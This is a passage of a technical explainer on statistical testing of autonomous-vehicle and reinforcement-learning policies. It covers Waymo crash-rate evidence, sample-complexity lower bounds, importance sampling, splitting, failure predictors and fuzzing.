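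The top row applies the zero-failure rule to miles instead of runs. The mileage in the bottom row depends on the test's power. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, cars that actually cause 20 percent fewer deaths would have only an even chance of passing. If they caused 5 percent fewer, the test would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

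The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within about a week. That distance demonstrates a death rate no higher than the human one only if there were no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three crashes in the combined category. A death would not have shown that the cars were worse than people, because even a fleet with half the human death rate has a 78 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. At the same pace, Waymo would need 41 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles, or 51 to reach 11 billion.

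Waymo has already driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, and computes its confidence intervals with exact Poisson and Clopper-Pearson methods. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20 percent difference would take 161 million miles, but a difference as large as Waymo's takes far fewer. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

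With so many miles, sampling error is no longer the main doubt about the injury figures. The human rate is an estimate, which Waymo raises to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Kalra and Paddock's human rates, however, cover all roads and all motor vehicles. The coin-toss calculation also requires a fixed policy. If Waymo changed its driving software along the way, the 271.3 million miles test several policies, and only the miles driven since the last change test the newest one.

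## The least number of samples a policy test needs

Counting failures doesn't show where in a run things go wrong. A tester with a generative model can draw transitions directly from the states that matter most. Ariu, Wang, Proutiere and Abe prove a lower bound on the average number of draws such a tester needs for discounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions. They also construct a test whose average number of draws approaches the bound as the error level δ goes to 0.

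### Fixed sampling proportions

The tester knows the policy, the rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of the starting states, but not the kernel. Before the test, the tester fixes a share ω(s, a) of the draws for each pair of state s and action a, with the shares adding up to 1. Each new draw goes to the pair with the fewest draws relative to its share. The tester may stop after any draw and give a verdict, so the total number of draws τ is random. The sample complexity is E[τ], the average number of draws under the true kernel. A procedure is δ-correct if its probability of a wrong verdict is at most δ under every admissible kernel.

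Most earlier theory on finding good policies bounded the number of draws for the worst possible MDP. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* argues that drawing evenly from all state-action pairs already matches such a bound, though it may waste many draws on an easy problem. The bound of Ariu and colleagues depends on the true kernel, so it is lower for easier problems.

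### Confusing kernels and the lower bound

A kernel is confusing if its correct verdict is the opposite of the one under the true kernel P. If the policy's value is above the threshold κ under P, the confusing kernels are those under which it is below κ. The test is hard if a confusing kernel produces almost the same data as P.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For two distributions p and q of the next state it is

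KL(p, q) = Σ p(s′) ln[ p(s′) / q(s′) ], with the sum over s′.

This is the average evidence against q from one draw when p is true. It is 0 only if p and q are the same. It is infinite if q rules out an outcome that p allows, because a single such outcome refutes q.

Ariu and colleagues prove that for any δ-correct procedure with proportions ω, the ratio E[τ] / ln(1/δ) is at least T\* in the limit as δ goes to 0, where

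1/T\* = inf Σ ω(s, a) KL( P(· | s, a), Q(· | s, a) ).

The sum is over all states and actions, and the infimum (the minimum, or the value approached if there is no minimum) is over all confusing kernels Q. For small δ, a test therefore needs at least about T\* ln(1/δ) draws on average. Lowering δ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent doubles this bound.

### Why no test can need fewer

The proof compares the true kernel P with a confusing kernel Q, for which a different verdict is right. A δ-correct procedure gives the verdict that is right for P with probability at least 1 − δ if P is true, and with probability at most δ if Q is true. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the data.

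Each draw from a pair (s, a) adds KL(P, Q) for that pair, on average, to the evidence for P over Q. If N(s, a) is the number of draws from the pair when the procedure stops, the average total evidence is

Σ E[N(s, a)] KL( P(· | s, a), Q(· | s, a) ).

The verdict is a summary of the data, and no summary can separate P from Q better than the data themselves. The total evidence must therefore be at least the divergence between the verdict's probabilities under P and under Q. Since these are at least 1 − δ and at most δ, that divergence is no less than

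kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln[ (1 − δ) / δ ],

where kl(p, q) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities p and q. At δ = 0.05 it is 2.65. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, derived this inequality for a simpler problem without states.

The inequality holds for every confusing kernel and is strictest for the one that most resembles P. Replacing E[N(s, a)] with ω(s, a) E[τ] gives E[τ] ≥ T\* kl(δ, 1 − δ), apart from small deviations from the planned shares ω(s, a). As δ shrinks, kl(δ, 1 − δ) approaches ln(1/δ), which gives the bound.

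This argument holds however the tester analyses the data, so a better statistical method cannot reduce the number of samples below the bound. Sampling in different proportions can lower the bound, as can knowledge that rules out some of the confusing kernels.

### One unknown crash rate

The bound is easiest to calculate when only one probability is unknown. Suppose each trip of the hypothetical vehicle is a single draw that ends in a crash or an arrival, with true crash rate p and limit c = 0.003. The confusing kernels are the crash rates on the other side of the limit, and those nearest to the limit are the hardest to tell from p. Therefore

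1/T\* = kl(p, c) = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − c) ].

For p = 0.001 this is about 0.000903, so T\* is about 1,107. At δ = 0.05, T\* ln(1/δ) is about 3,300 trips.

The number 0.000903 also explains the length of the sequential probability ratio test. If the true rate is 0.001, the logarithm of the test's ratio falls by an average of 0.000903 per trip, and it must fall by ln 20, about 3, before the policy passes. The test takes roughly 3,100 trips on average, close to the lower bound of 2,930, which uses 2.65 in place of ln 20. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this test is known to need the fewest samples on average among tests that choose between two fully specified hypotheses.

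If the true crash rate is 0, the first term of kl(p, c) is 0 and T\* ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − c)). The zero-failure test uses the same formula, which gives 998 trips.

| True crash rate | T\* | T\* ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,107 | 3,300 |
| 0.002 | 5,300 | 15,800 |
| 0.0025 | 22,600 | 67,600 |
| 0.0029 | 592,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.004 | 6,600 | 19,800 |
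| 0.008 | 350 | 1,050 |

Near the limit, kl(p, c) is roughly (p − c)² / [2c(1 − c)], so halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of trips the test needs. At the limit, T\* is infinite. The sequential probability ratio test avoids this growth because it has an indifference region, which a δ-correct test lacks. A δ-correct test must pass a policy with a crash rate of 0.0029 at least 95 percent of the time, even if the operator wouldn't mind rejecting that policy.

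For a fixed δ, a test needs even more than T\* ln(1/δ) samples very close to the threshold. Kaufmann and colleagues cite results on comparing two or more options whose average rewards differ by a small gap Δ. The number of samples needed grows like (1/Δ²) ln ln(1/Δ), whereas T\* ln(1/δ) grows only like 1/Δ². The extra factor is small in practice, about 2.2 at Δ = 0.0001.

Stopping early may also save fewer samples than it does in the sequential probability ratio test. When δ is small, that test needs about a quarter as many samples as the best fixed-size test to tell apart two fully specified normal distributions. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when the task is to find the better of two normal distributions with unknown means and known variances. With yes-or-no outcomes, a fixed-size test can need fewer samples than a sequential one. But to choose that size well,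 the tester must know roughly how hard the problem is, while a sequential test adjusts to the difficulty.

### Choosing where to draw

The proportions ω can make a large difference to the number of samples needed. Suppose one trip in 100 passes through a dangerous junction and one in ten of those trips ends in a crash there, so the overall crash rate is again 0.001. The tester knows that crashes happen only at the junction, but knows neither probability. Each draw can test either whether a vehicle starting the route reaches the junction or whether a vehicle at the junction crashes. A kernel is confusing if the product of its two probabilities is above 0.003.

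| Draws at the start | Draws at the junction | T\* | T\* ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1,110 | 3,300 |
| 75% | 25% | 215 | 640 |
| 50% | 50% | 257 | 770 |
| 10% | 90% | 1,110 | 3,300 |

Ordinary trips produce almost the proportions in the top row, because only one vehicle in 100 reaches the junction. T\* is then about the same as when the tester only counts crashes, so recording which vehicles passed the junction gains almost nothing. A tester who instead takes a quarter of the draws by starting vehicles at the junction needs about a fifth as many draws in total. If 90 percent of the draws are at the junction, the tester learns too little about how often vehicles get there. The most confusing kernel then leaves the crash probability at the junction almost unchanged and nearly triples the share of vehicles that reach it.

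The best proportions depend on probabilities the tester doesn't know. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* re-estimates good proportions after every draw, and its lower bound assumes the best possible ω. Ariu and colleagues keep the proportions ω fixed and leave adaptive sampling to future work, so their test is optimal only for the proportions it is given. With those in the top row, it would count as optimal even though a tester using better proportions could need only a fifth as many draws.

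### Bandits and prior knowledge

Ariu and colleagues describe policy testing as a generalisation of the thresholding bandit problem, which has no states. A bandit has several options, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. The tester samples the arms and decides which averages are above a threshold.

*An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) gives a lower bound on the probability of error for a fixed number of draws. The bound falls exponentially as the number of draws grows, but more slowly the closer the arms' averages are to the threshold. It holds even for a tester who knows how far each arm's average is from the threshold, but not on which side it lies.

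Other kinds of prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (Garivier, Ménard and Rossi, 2017) studies clinical trials that look for the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target. Its lower bound has the same form, T\* times kl(δ, 1 − δ). Knowing that toxicity rises with the dose removes many of the confusing alternatives. Suppose two doses have average toxicities of 2 and 4, the target is 6, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The paper's formulas give a T\* of 2 without this knowledge and about 0.22 with it, so the trial needs about a ninth as many patients.

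The same reasoning applies to policy tests. Ariu and colleagues allow any kernel, including ones where the agent jumps between states that aren't connected in reality. A tester who knows that certain transitions are impossible could exclude the kernels that allow them, which can lower T\* but never raise it.

### When the confusing kernels form a non-convex set

Using T\* in a test requires finding the most confusing kernel. With a single crash rate, this kernel is easy to find because it lies at the threshold. In an MDP, the confusing kernels can form a non-convex set, so a mixture of two confusing kernels may not be confusing.

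Ariu and colleagues give an example with three states, one action in each, and γ = 0.9. A run is equally likely to begin in any state, and it stays in state 3 once it gets there. They shift the rewards so that the threshold is 0. The example is equivalent to an unshifted one in which state 1 gives a reward of 0, states 2 and 3 give 1, and the threshold is 8.8.

| Kernel | From state 1 | From state 2 | Policy's value | Verdict |
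|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | Always to 2 | Always stays in 2 | 9.67 | Above |
| Q₂ | To 2 or 3, with equal chances | Always to 1 | 8.94 | Above |
| P, the average of Q₁ and Q₂ | To 2 (75%) or 3 (25%) | To 1 or stays in 2, with equal chances | 8.65 | Below |

If P is the true kernel, both Q₁ and Q₂ are confusing, but their average is P itself, which is not.

The value is low when the agent keeps coming back to state 1. A run that starts in state 1 visits it once under Q₁, twice on average under Q₂ and four times on average under P. To return, the agent has to move from state 1 to state 2 and then back. Q₁ prevents the second move and Q₂ makes the first less likely. Averaging the two kernels weakens both obstacles, so the agent returns more often under P than under either kernel alone.

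Algorithms usually search for the most confusing kernel by improving a candidate in small steps. In a non-convex set, the search can end at a kernel that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The tester would then overestimate the evidence against the other verdict and might stop sampling too early.

*Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* gives a two-state example of the same obstacle. It replaces T\* with a larger number that has an explicit formula, so its method needs more samples. Ariu and colleagues instead search within a given KL divergence for the kernel that is worst for the test's current verdict, and they turn this search into planning in a "reversed" MDP.

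### The stopping rule

Their test, Policy Testing with Static Sampling (PTST), keeps a running estimate P̂ of the kernel, made up of the observed frequencies. After t draws, N(s, a) of them from each pair, it finds the kernel that contradicts the verdict under P̂ and fits the data best. It stops when even this kernel fits badly enough:

min Σ N(s, a) KL( P̂(· | s, a), Q(· | s, a) ) ≥ β(t, δ),

where the minimum is over all kernels Q whose verdict differs from that of P̂. The verdict under P̂ is then the result of the test. With S states, the threshold for the evidence is

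β(t, δ) = ln(1/δ) + (S − 1) Σ ln( e[1 + N(s, a)/(S − 1)] ),

with the sum over all states and actions.

The rule's error probability is at most δ because of an inequality from *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020), which bounds how far observed frequencies can stray from the true probabilities at all sample sizes at once. Applied to all the pairs together, it implies that the probability of the sum Σ N(s, a) KL(P̂, P) ever reaching β(t, δ) is at most δ. If PTST stops with the wrong verdict, the true kernel P is one of the kernels that contradict P̂. Even the best-fitting of these has a sum of at least β(t, δ), so P does too, and this happens with probability at most δ. The tester can check the rule after every draw because the inequality covers every possible stopping time.

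Ariu and colleagues prove that PTST has an error probability of at most δ for every δ. They also prove that its average number of draws, divided by ln(1/δ), approaches T\* as δ goes to 0. This limit gives little information about the average number of draws at ordinary values of δ.

For the single crash rate, each trip has two possible outcomes, and β after n trips is ln(1/δ) + 1 + ln(1 + n). At δ = 0.05 and an observed crash rate of 0.001, the evidence reaches β after about 15,100 trips, while T\* ln(1/δ) is 3,300. With no crashes, the numbers are about 4,100 and 998. The relative gap narrows only when δ is tiny. At δ = 10⁻¹⁵ and an observed rate of 0.001, the rule needs about 51,300 trips, while T\* ln(1/δ) is about 38,200.

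The effect is much stronger with more states. In an MDP with five states and five actions, after 1,000 draws from each of the 25 state-action pairs, the second term of β is about 650. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁵ adds only about 30 to β. At that sample size, ln(1/δ) would match the second term only if δ were about 10⁻²⁸³. At any error level that people would use, the second term, which does not depend on T\*, largely determines how long the test runs.

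### Experiments

Ariu and colleagues tested PTST on three MDPs with two, three and five states, each with as many actions as states. They set γ = 0.9, sampled all state-action pairs equally often, varied δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁵, and averaged the results over 30 instances. PTST stopped sooner than the baseline, KLB-TS, at every δ in all three MDPs, and its advantage tended to grow with the size of the MDP.

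Ariu and colleagues built their baseline from KLB-TS, the algorithm in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*. They turned it into a test by adding a second policy with a value exactly at the threshold, and they removed its ability to choose where to sample. Its stopping rule does not use the fact that the second policy's value is known, so the baseline had a harder task than PTST. A method that simply estimates the policy's value would have been a more demanding comparison. In its original experiments, KLB-TS also needed more samples than its asymptotic guarantee at moderate δ, and matched the guarantee only at δ = 10⁻¹⁴.

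The experiments used a modified version of the algorithm from the proofs. Ariu and colleagues searched for the worst kernel with a heuristic and allowed it at most 20 steps, far fewer than the theory requires. A search that stops early can miss a kernel that would have kept the test going, so the guarantee on the error probability doesn't strictly cover the version they ran. Even with this shortcut, the search took longer as the MDPs grew.

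### Large systems and rare disasters

The number of states limits the method in another way. With 1,000 states and ten actions, β is already about 10 million after one draw from each state-action pair, because the rule treats every transition as possible and unknown. Counting failures in complete runs avoids this problem. PTST is therefore better suited to small models, or to systems with only a few uncertain probabilities if the rule is adapted to use what is already known.

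The proofs also assume that a run can begin in any state and that the policy takes every action with positive probability. A deterministic policy is a minor exception, since actions it never takes don't affect its value. The first assumption excludes a system that always starts in the same state, like the vehicle at the beginning of its route. The test also requires a generative model. Ariu and colleagues leave the case of a single continuous run to future work, noting that such a run may never return to some states. They suggest that their approach could extend to estimating a policy's value and to finding the best policy, though the second would require a more sophisticated search.

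PTST tests an expected discounted value, so a policy with a high average reward can pass even if one run in 1,000 ends in disaster. Making the value depend only on failures doesn't fully solve this, because the theory requires a discount factor below 1, which gives late failures too little weight.

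## Searching for failures and estimating their rate with fewer runs

Most runs of a good policy end without a failure, so the tester learns little from them. A tester with a simulator can find failures in far fewer runs by choosing the conditions for each run, such as the weather, the starting position or the behaviour of other vehicles. Estimating the failure rate from these runs is harder, because the tester must correct for having chosen the conditions.

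### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. It uses "disturbance" for everything in a run that the system doesn't control, and p(x) for the probability of a disturbance x.

| Task | What the tester looks for | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any disturbance that makes the system fail | Failure is possible |
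| Most-likely failure analysis | The failing disturbance with the highest p(x) | The failure probability is at least p(x) |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of all failing disturbances | How often the system fails |

Falsification can use random search, but it is usually faster when guided by a score that falls as the system gets closer to failing. For a vehicle, the score could be its smallest distance from any other vehicle during the run. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly changes the disturbance to lower the score. Corso and colleagues warn that such scores can have many local minima, where every small change raises the score even though a failure exists elsewhere.

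For a fixed policy in an MDP, the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. Finding the most likely failing run is therefore a shortest-path problem in which each transition has length −ln P(s′ | s, a). The probability of that run can be a small part of the total failure probability. For example, if a hypothetical machine breaks with probability 0.001 and carries on with probability 0.9 at each step, its most likely failure is breaking at the first step, with probability 0.001. Breaking at the second step has probability 0.0009, at the third 0.00081, and so on. The total is 0.01, ten times the probability of the most likely failure.

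### What a search that finds nothing shows

After n runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure probability below about 3/n. The rule assumes that each run is drawn independently from the ordinary distribution of conditions. A search algorithm breaks this assumption because it chooses each run based on the earlier ones. Its chance of missing every failure depends on where the failures are, which the tester doesn't know.

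Suppose a vehicle crashes whenever the sun is low, which happens on one trip in 20. A search that starts with icy roads and keeps following the smallest distances may simulate 10,000 icy trips without a crash because it never tries a low sun, even though the crash rate is 0.05. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) also argues that search methods for testing policies give no assurance of safety when they find no failures, because they have no proper measure of how much they have covered.

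A search that finds no failures can still bound the failure probability if the tester knows the distribution of the runs. The tester can reserve some runs for ordinary random draws. If the tester fixes their number at 998 in advance and none of them fails, the failure probability is below 0.003 with 95 percent confidence, however the search used the other runs. The tester can also try every starting state. If a system has 4,096 possible starting states and the starting state alone determines the outcome, 4,096 runs without a failure, one from each state, prove that the system never fails. If chance also affects the outcome, one run per state isn't enough.

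The share of runs that fail during a search isn't the policy's failure rate. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy in the CARLA simulator. About 15 percent of the runs from the most productive search method led to a new crash, compared with 7 percent of random runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the conditions from a proposal distribution q that makes failures more common, then uses weights to correct for the change. Let C be 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n runs is

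P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Cᵢ, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true failure probability. To see why, let f(x) be the probability that a run under condition x fails. The tester draws x with probability q(x), and the run then contributes w(x)f(x) on average. The expected contribution of one run is therefore

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x),

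which is the failure probability under the ordinary distribution. For q to cancel, it must be positive wherever p(x)f(x) is positive. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) gives the same condition: the proposal has to be able to produce every condition that can lead to failure. The weights don't correct errors in p itself.

Suppose one trip in 100 is icy, a tenth of icy trips end in a crash, and no other trips do. The crash rate is 0.001. If the tester makes half of the simulated trips icy, each icy trip has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Out of 1,000 trips, about 500 are icy and 50 end in a crash, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001. Its relative error is about 14 percent. If only one simulated trip in 100 were icy, the tester would need about 53,000 trips for the same precision.

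The tester can also change the transition probabilities during a run. The run's weight is then the product of the ratios P(s′ | s, a)/Q(s′ | s, a) over all its steps, where Q gives the changed probabilities. These products can vary enormously in long runs. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000.

Any proposal that meets the condition is right on average, so the best one is the one with the smallest variance. Uesato and colleagues give the solution. The variance depends on q only through Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x), and this sum is smallest when

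q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x).

If one condition is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as another, the best proposal multiplies its share of the runs by a factor ten times as large. If the condition fully determines the outcome, f(x) is always 0 or 1, and the best proposal is the ordinary distribution restricted to the failures. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know the failure probability to construct this proposal.

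In practice the tester has to approximate the best proposal. A common approach, described in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), is to build a surrogate, a statistical model of the system that takes little compute to run, and use it to choose where to sample.

### When the proposal misses some failures

Now suppose that one trip in 100 is foggy and that a tenth of foggy trips also end in a crash. The true crash rate is then 0.002. The tester doesn't know that fog is dangerous, and the proposal makes only one trip in 10,000 foggy, so a foggy trip has a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100.

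In 1,000 trips, the chance of seeing a foggy crash is about 1 percent. In the other 99 percent of cases, the tester sees about 50 icy crashes and estimates the rate at 0.001, which is half the true rate. The true rate is far outside the 95 percent interval, which runs from about 0.0007 to 0.0013. When a foggy crash does occur, it adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimate. These rare overestimates balance the many underestimates, so the method is still unbiased.

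*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this problem under-coverage. The estimate can fall far too low even as the tester sees more failures than before. The 50 icy crashes look like plenty of data, and the tester can't tell from them that another kind of crash is missing.

### Bounds from limited weights

One remedy is to limit the weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from a surrogate distribution aimed at likely failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. The proposal is then at least (1 − α)p(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). This allows them to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most

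P̂ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7W ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)],

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The bound holds for any number of runs from two up, and it remains valid if the surrogate misses some failures.

In the example with ice and fog, the tester could draw half of the trips from the ordinary distribution and make the other half icy. No weight then exceeds 2. About 50 of 10,000 trips are foggy, and about five of those end in a crash. With typical results and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.005, which is above the true rate of 0.002. But plain counting gives a tighter bound of about 0.003, using the exact method with 20 crashes in 10,000 ordinary trips.

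The bound is loose because of its last term, which is about 8.6W/n at δ = 0.05 even if the variance is 0. The zero-failure rule gives 3/n, so no choice of proposal lets a tester use this bound to show that a rate is below a limit with fewer runs than the zero-failure test. Without the fog, when the surrogate is right about where the crashes happen, the bound beats plain counting only after about 150,000 trips. That many ordinary trips would include about 150 crashes. The method is useful when the true rate is only a little below the limit and the tester can do many runs.

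The experiments of Dietrich and colleagues fit this pattern, since neither failure probability was very small. In the first, a vehicle had to brake behind another one. They chose the starting conditions by assuming that the braking vehicle could decelerate at 8 m/s², but the simulated vehicle could reach only 3 m/s², and it failed with probability 0.00845. The gap between their bound and this probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain counting. The faster rate can't last indefinitely, because the mixture always includes some runs that don't fail, which keeps V above 0.

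The second experiment tested whether a quadrotor drone stayed within a range of heights. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs and δ set to one in a million, the paper's bound was 0.0138 and plain counting gave 0.0143. The surrogate missed some of the failures.

### Splitting

Splitting starts extra runs from states part of the way to a failure, without changing any probabilities. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. The tester divides the states into levels that lead towards failure, estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies these estimates to estimate the probability of failure. When a run reaches a new level, the tester saves its state and starts further runs from there. Restarting from saved states requires a local simulator.

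Suppose a failure requires five steps in a row to go wrong, each with probability 0.1 once the earlier ones have. The failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 900 draws at each step, 4,500 in total, the squared relative error of each estimate is

0.9 / (0.1 × 900) = 0.01.

The squared relative error of a product of independent estimates is roughly the sum of their squared relative errors. Here that sum is 0.05, so the product has a relative error of about 22 percent.

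Plain counting has a squared relative error of about 1/(np), so it needs 1/(0.05 × 0.00001) = 2 million full runs to reach the same precision. Most of these runs would end after the first step, but together they would still take about 2.2 million one-step draws, nearly 500 times as many as splitting.

With only two levels, each with a probability of about 0.003, the tester would need about 25,000 draws for the same precision. The example is a best case because every run that reaches a level has the same chance of going further. In a real system, two states at the same level may differ greatly in how close they are to failure.

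Dengler and colleagues show that splitting can miss failures when its levels ignore important information. In their model, a system fails if four components break in a certain order within a time limit. From 318 million plain simulations, they estimated the probability of failure at about 5 in 10 million. They then gave each method only 50,000 runs. Plain simulation produced no failures, and neither did splitting when its levels depended on which components were broken but not on how long the others had left. Both methods gave an estimate of 0 with a margin of error of 0. When the levels took the timers into account, all five versions of splitting gave intervals that contained the true probability. The researchers had designed the model to bring out this difference.

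Engineers who study structural reliability use a related method called subset simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that the method replaces one rare event with a sequence of more frequent ones, each inside the one before. These events are usually defined by thresholds on a continuous score, such as the load on a beam. Uesato and colleagues decided against such methods because their only signal was whether a run had failed.

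### Predictors learned from weaker agents

To choose a good proposal, Uesato and colleagues needed to know which starting conditions were dangerous. Their simulated humanoid fell so rarely that its runs contained almost no failures. But earlier versions had fallen often during training, and the training log recorded their starting conditions and outcomes. The researchers used this log to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.

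To search for a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They tested five agents for each task. In the median case, the method needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for simulated driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. When they included the time spent training the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

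They also used the predictor for importance sampling, which estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three in 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and in 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These gains, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate requires the predictor to identify every important dangerous region rather than just one.

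The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the probability of failure is the product of one factor for the starting condition and another for the agent, the predictor can learn the first factor from weak agents. Errors in the second don't matter, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change the proposal. Uesato and colleagues say that real agents don't fit this formula exactly, and that the method is insufficient if the final agent fails in entirely different ways. They could confirm that the predictor had good coverage because they had also run 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes, a check that a tester with a small budget can't make.

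In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' failures during training recur once the agents are fully trained. They took starting conditions from the training logs of three agents and ran the fully trained agents from the same conditions.

| Task | Conditions rerun | Logged failures that now pass | Logged passes that now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
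| Keeping a humanoid upright | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving on a track | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

About 60 percent of the logged failures in the parking and humanoid tasks no longer occurred. More than half of the final humanoid's failures came from conditions the log recorded as passes. A tester who reran only the logged failures would miss these.

A predictor trained on the log can still be useful because it can learn which kinds of conditions are dangerous. The method of Xu and colleagues learns how episodes unfold step by step, predicts an episode for each new condition, and selects the conditions most likely to lead to failure. Out of 50 conditions selected this way, an average of 14.5 produced new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best earlier methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. At the final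 agents' failure rates, 50 random conditions would produce about one failure in parking, three for the humanoid and six in driving, so the earlier methods were hardly better than random testing on the driving task.

### Fuzzing and metamorphic testing

Fuzzing is a software testing technique that randomly changes inputs, runs the program on them and keeps the promising ones for further changes. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, applies it to policies. It gives priority to starting states where a small change has a large effect on the reward. It keeps a changed state if the policy then gets less reward, or if the run goes through states unlike those in earlier runs. This second rule, called coverage guidance, was the method's main new feature.

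In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the fuzzer stored the final states of its runs instead of the starting states, so it then changed situations in which the policy had already succeeded or failed. They rewrote the method and tried it on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each. A simpler fuzzer without coverage guidance found at least as many failures in every task, and 175 percent more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Both fuzzers beat random testing in every task except spacecraft landing, where the policy failed only about 0.5 percent of the time.

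Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing, giving each method 12 hours per task. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz, which found the most crashes in all three tasks.

| Task | MDPFuzz | Random testing | Rank of random testing among six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill | 5,861 | 5,731 | 2nd |
| Walking on two legs | 11,945 | 8,026 | 2nd |
| Driving in CARLA | 291 | 157 | 4th |

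Random testing did well in the two simpler tasks partly because it spends no time choosing what to try next. Finding more crashes did not mean finding more kinds of crash. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while random testing's fell into about six. The methods also found crashes from largely different starting states, so each missed many failures that the others found. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should therefore look for varied failures rather than as many as possible.

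All these methods need a rule that recognises a failure. Metamorphic testing can be used when no such rule exists or the rule is hard to compute. It checks whether the results of related inputs compare as they should. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, which should return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a), whatever that result is. For a policy, the tester can remove an obstacle from a task that the policy has solved, and if the policy fails the easier version, it has a fault.

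Such a violation reveals a fault, but Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gimitest* that passing these checks doesn't prove a policy is correct. A policy that fails both versions of the task also passes. In an MDP with random transitions, a single violation may instead be due to chance, so the tester has to compare failure rates over many runs of each version.

### Failures that another policy would avoid

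Some failures are unavoidable. A simulated car that starts one metre from a wall at high speed will crash under every policy. Researchers who test policies use "bug" for a failure that another policy would have avoided. In an MDP, a policy has a bug in a state if its probability of failure from that state is higher than the minimum over all policies, and finding that minimum is a planning problem.

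The tester needs only one policy that does better to confirm a bug. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded under the same conditions. This check misses any bug that the two policies share. If chance affects the outcome, the second policy may have succeeded by luck, so one success is weak evidence.

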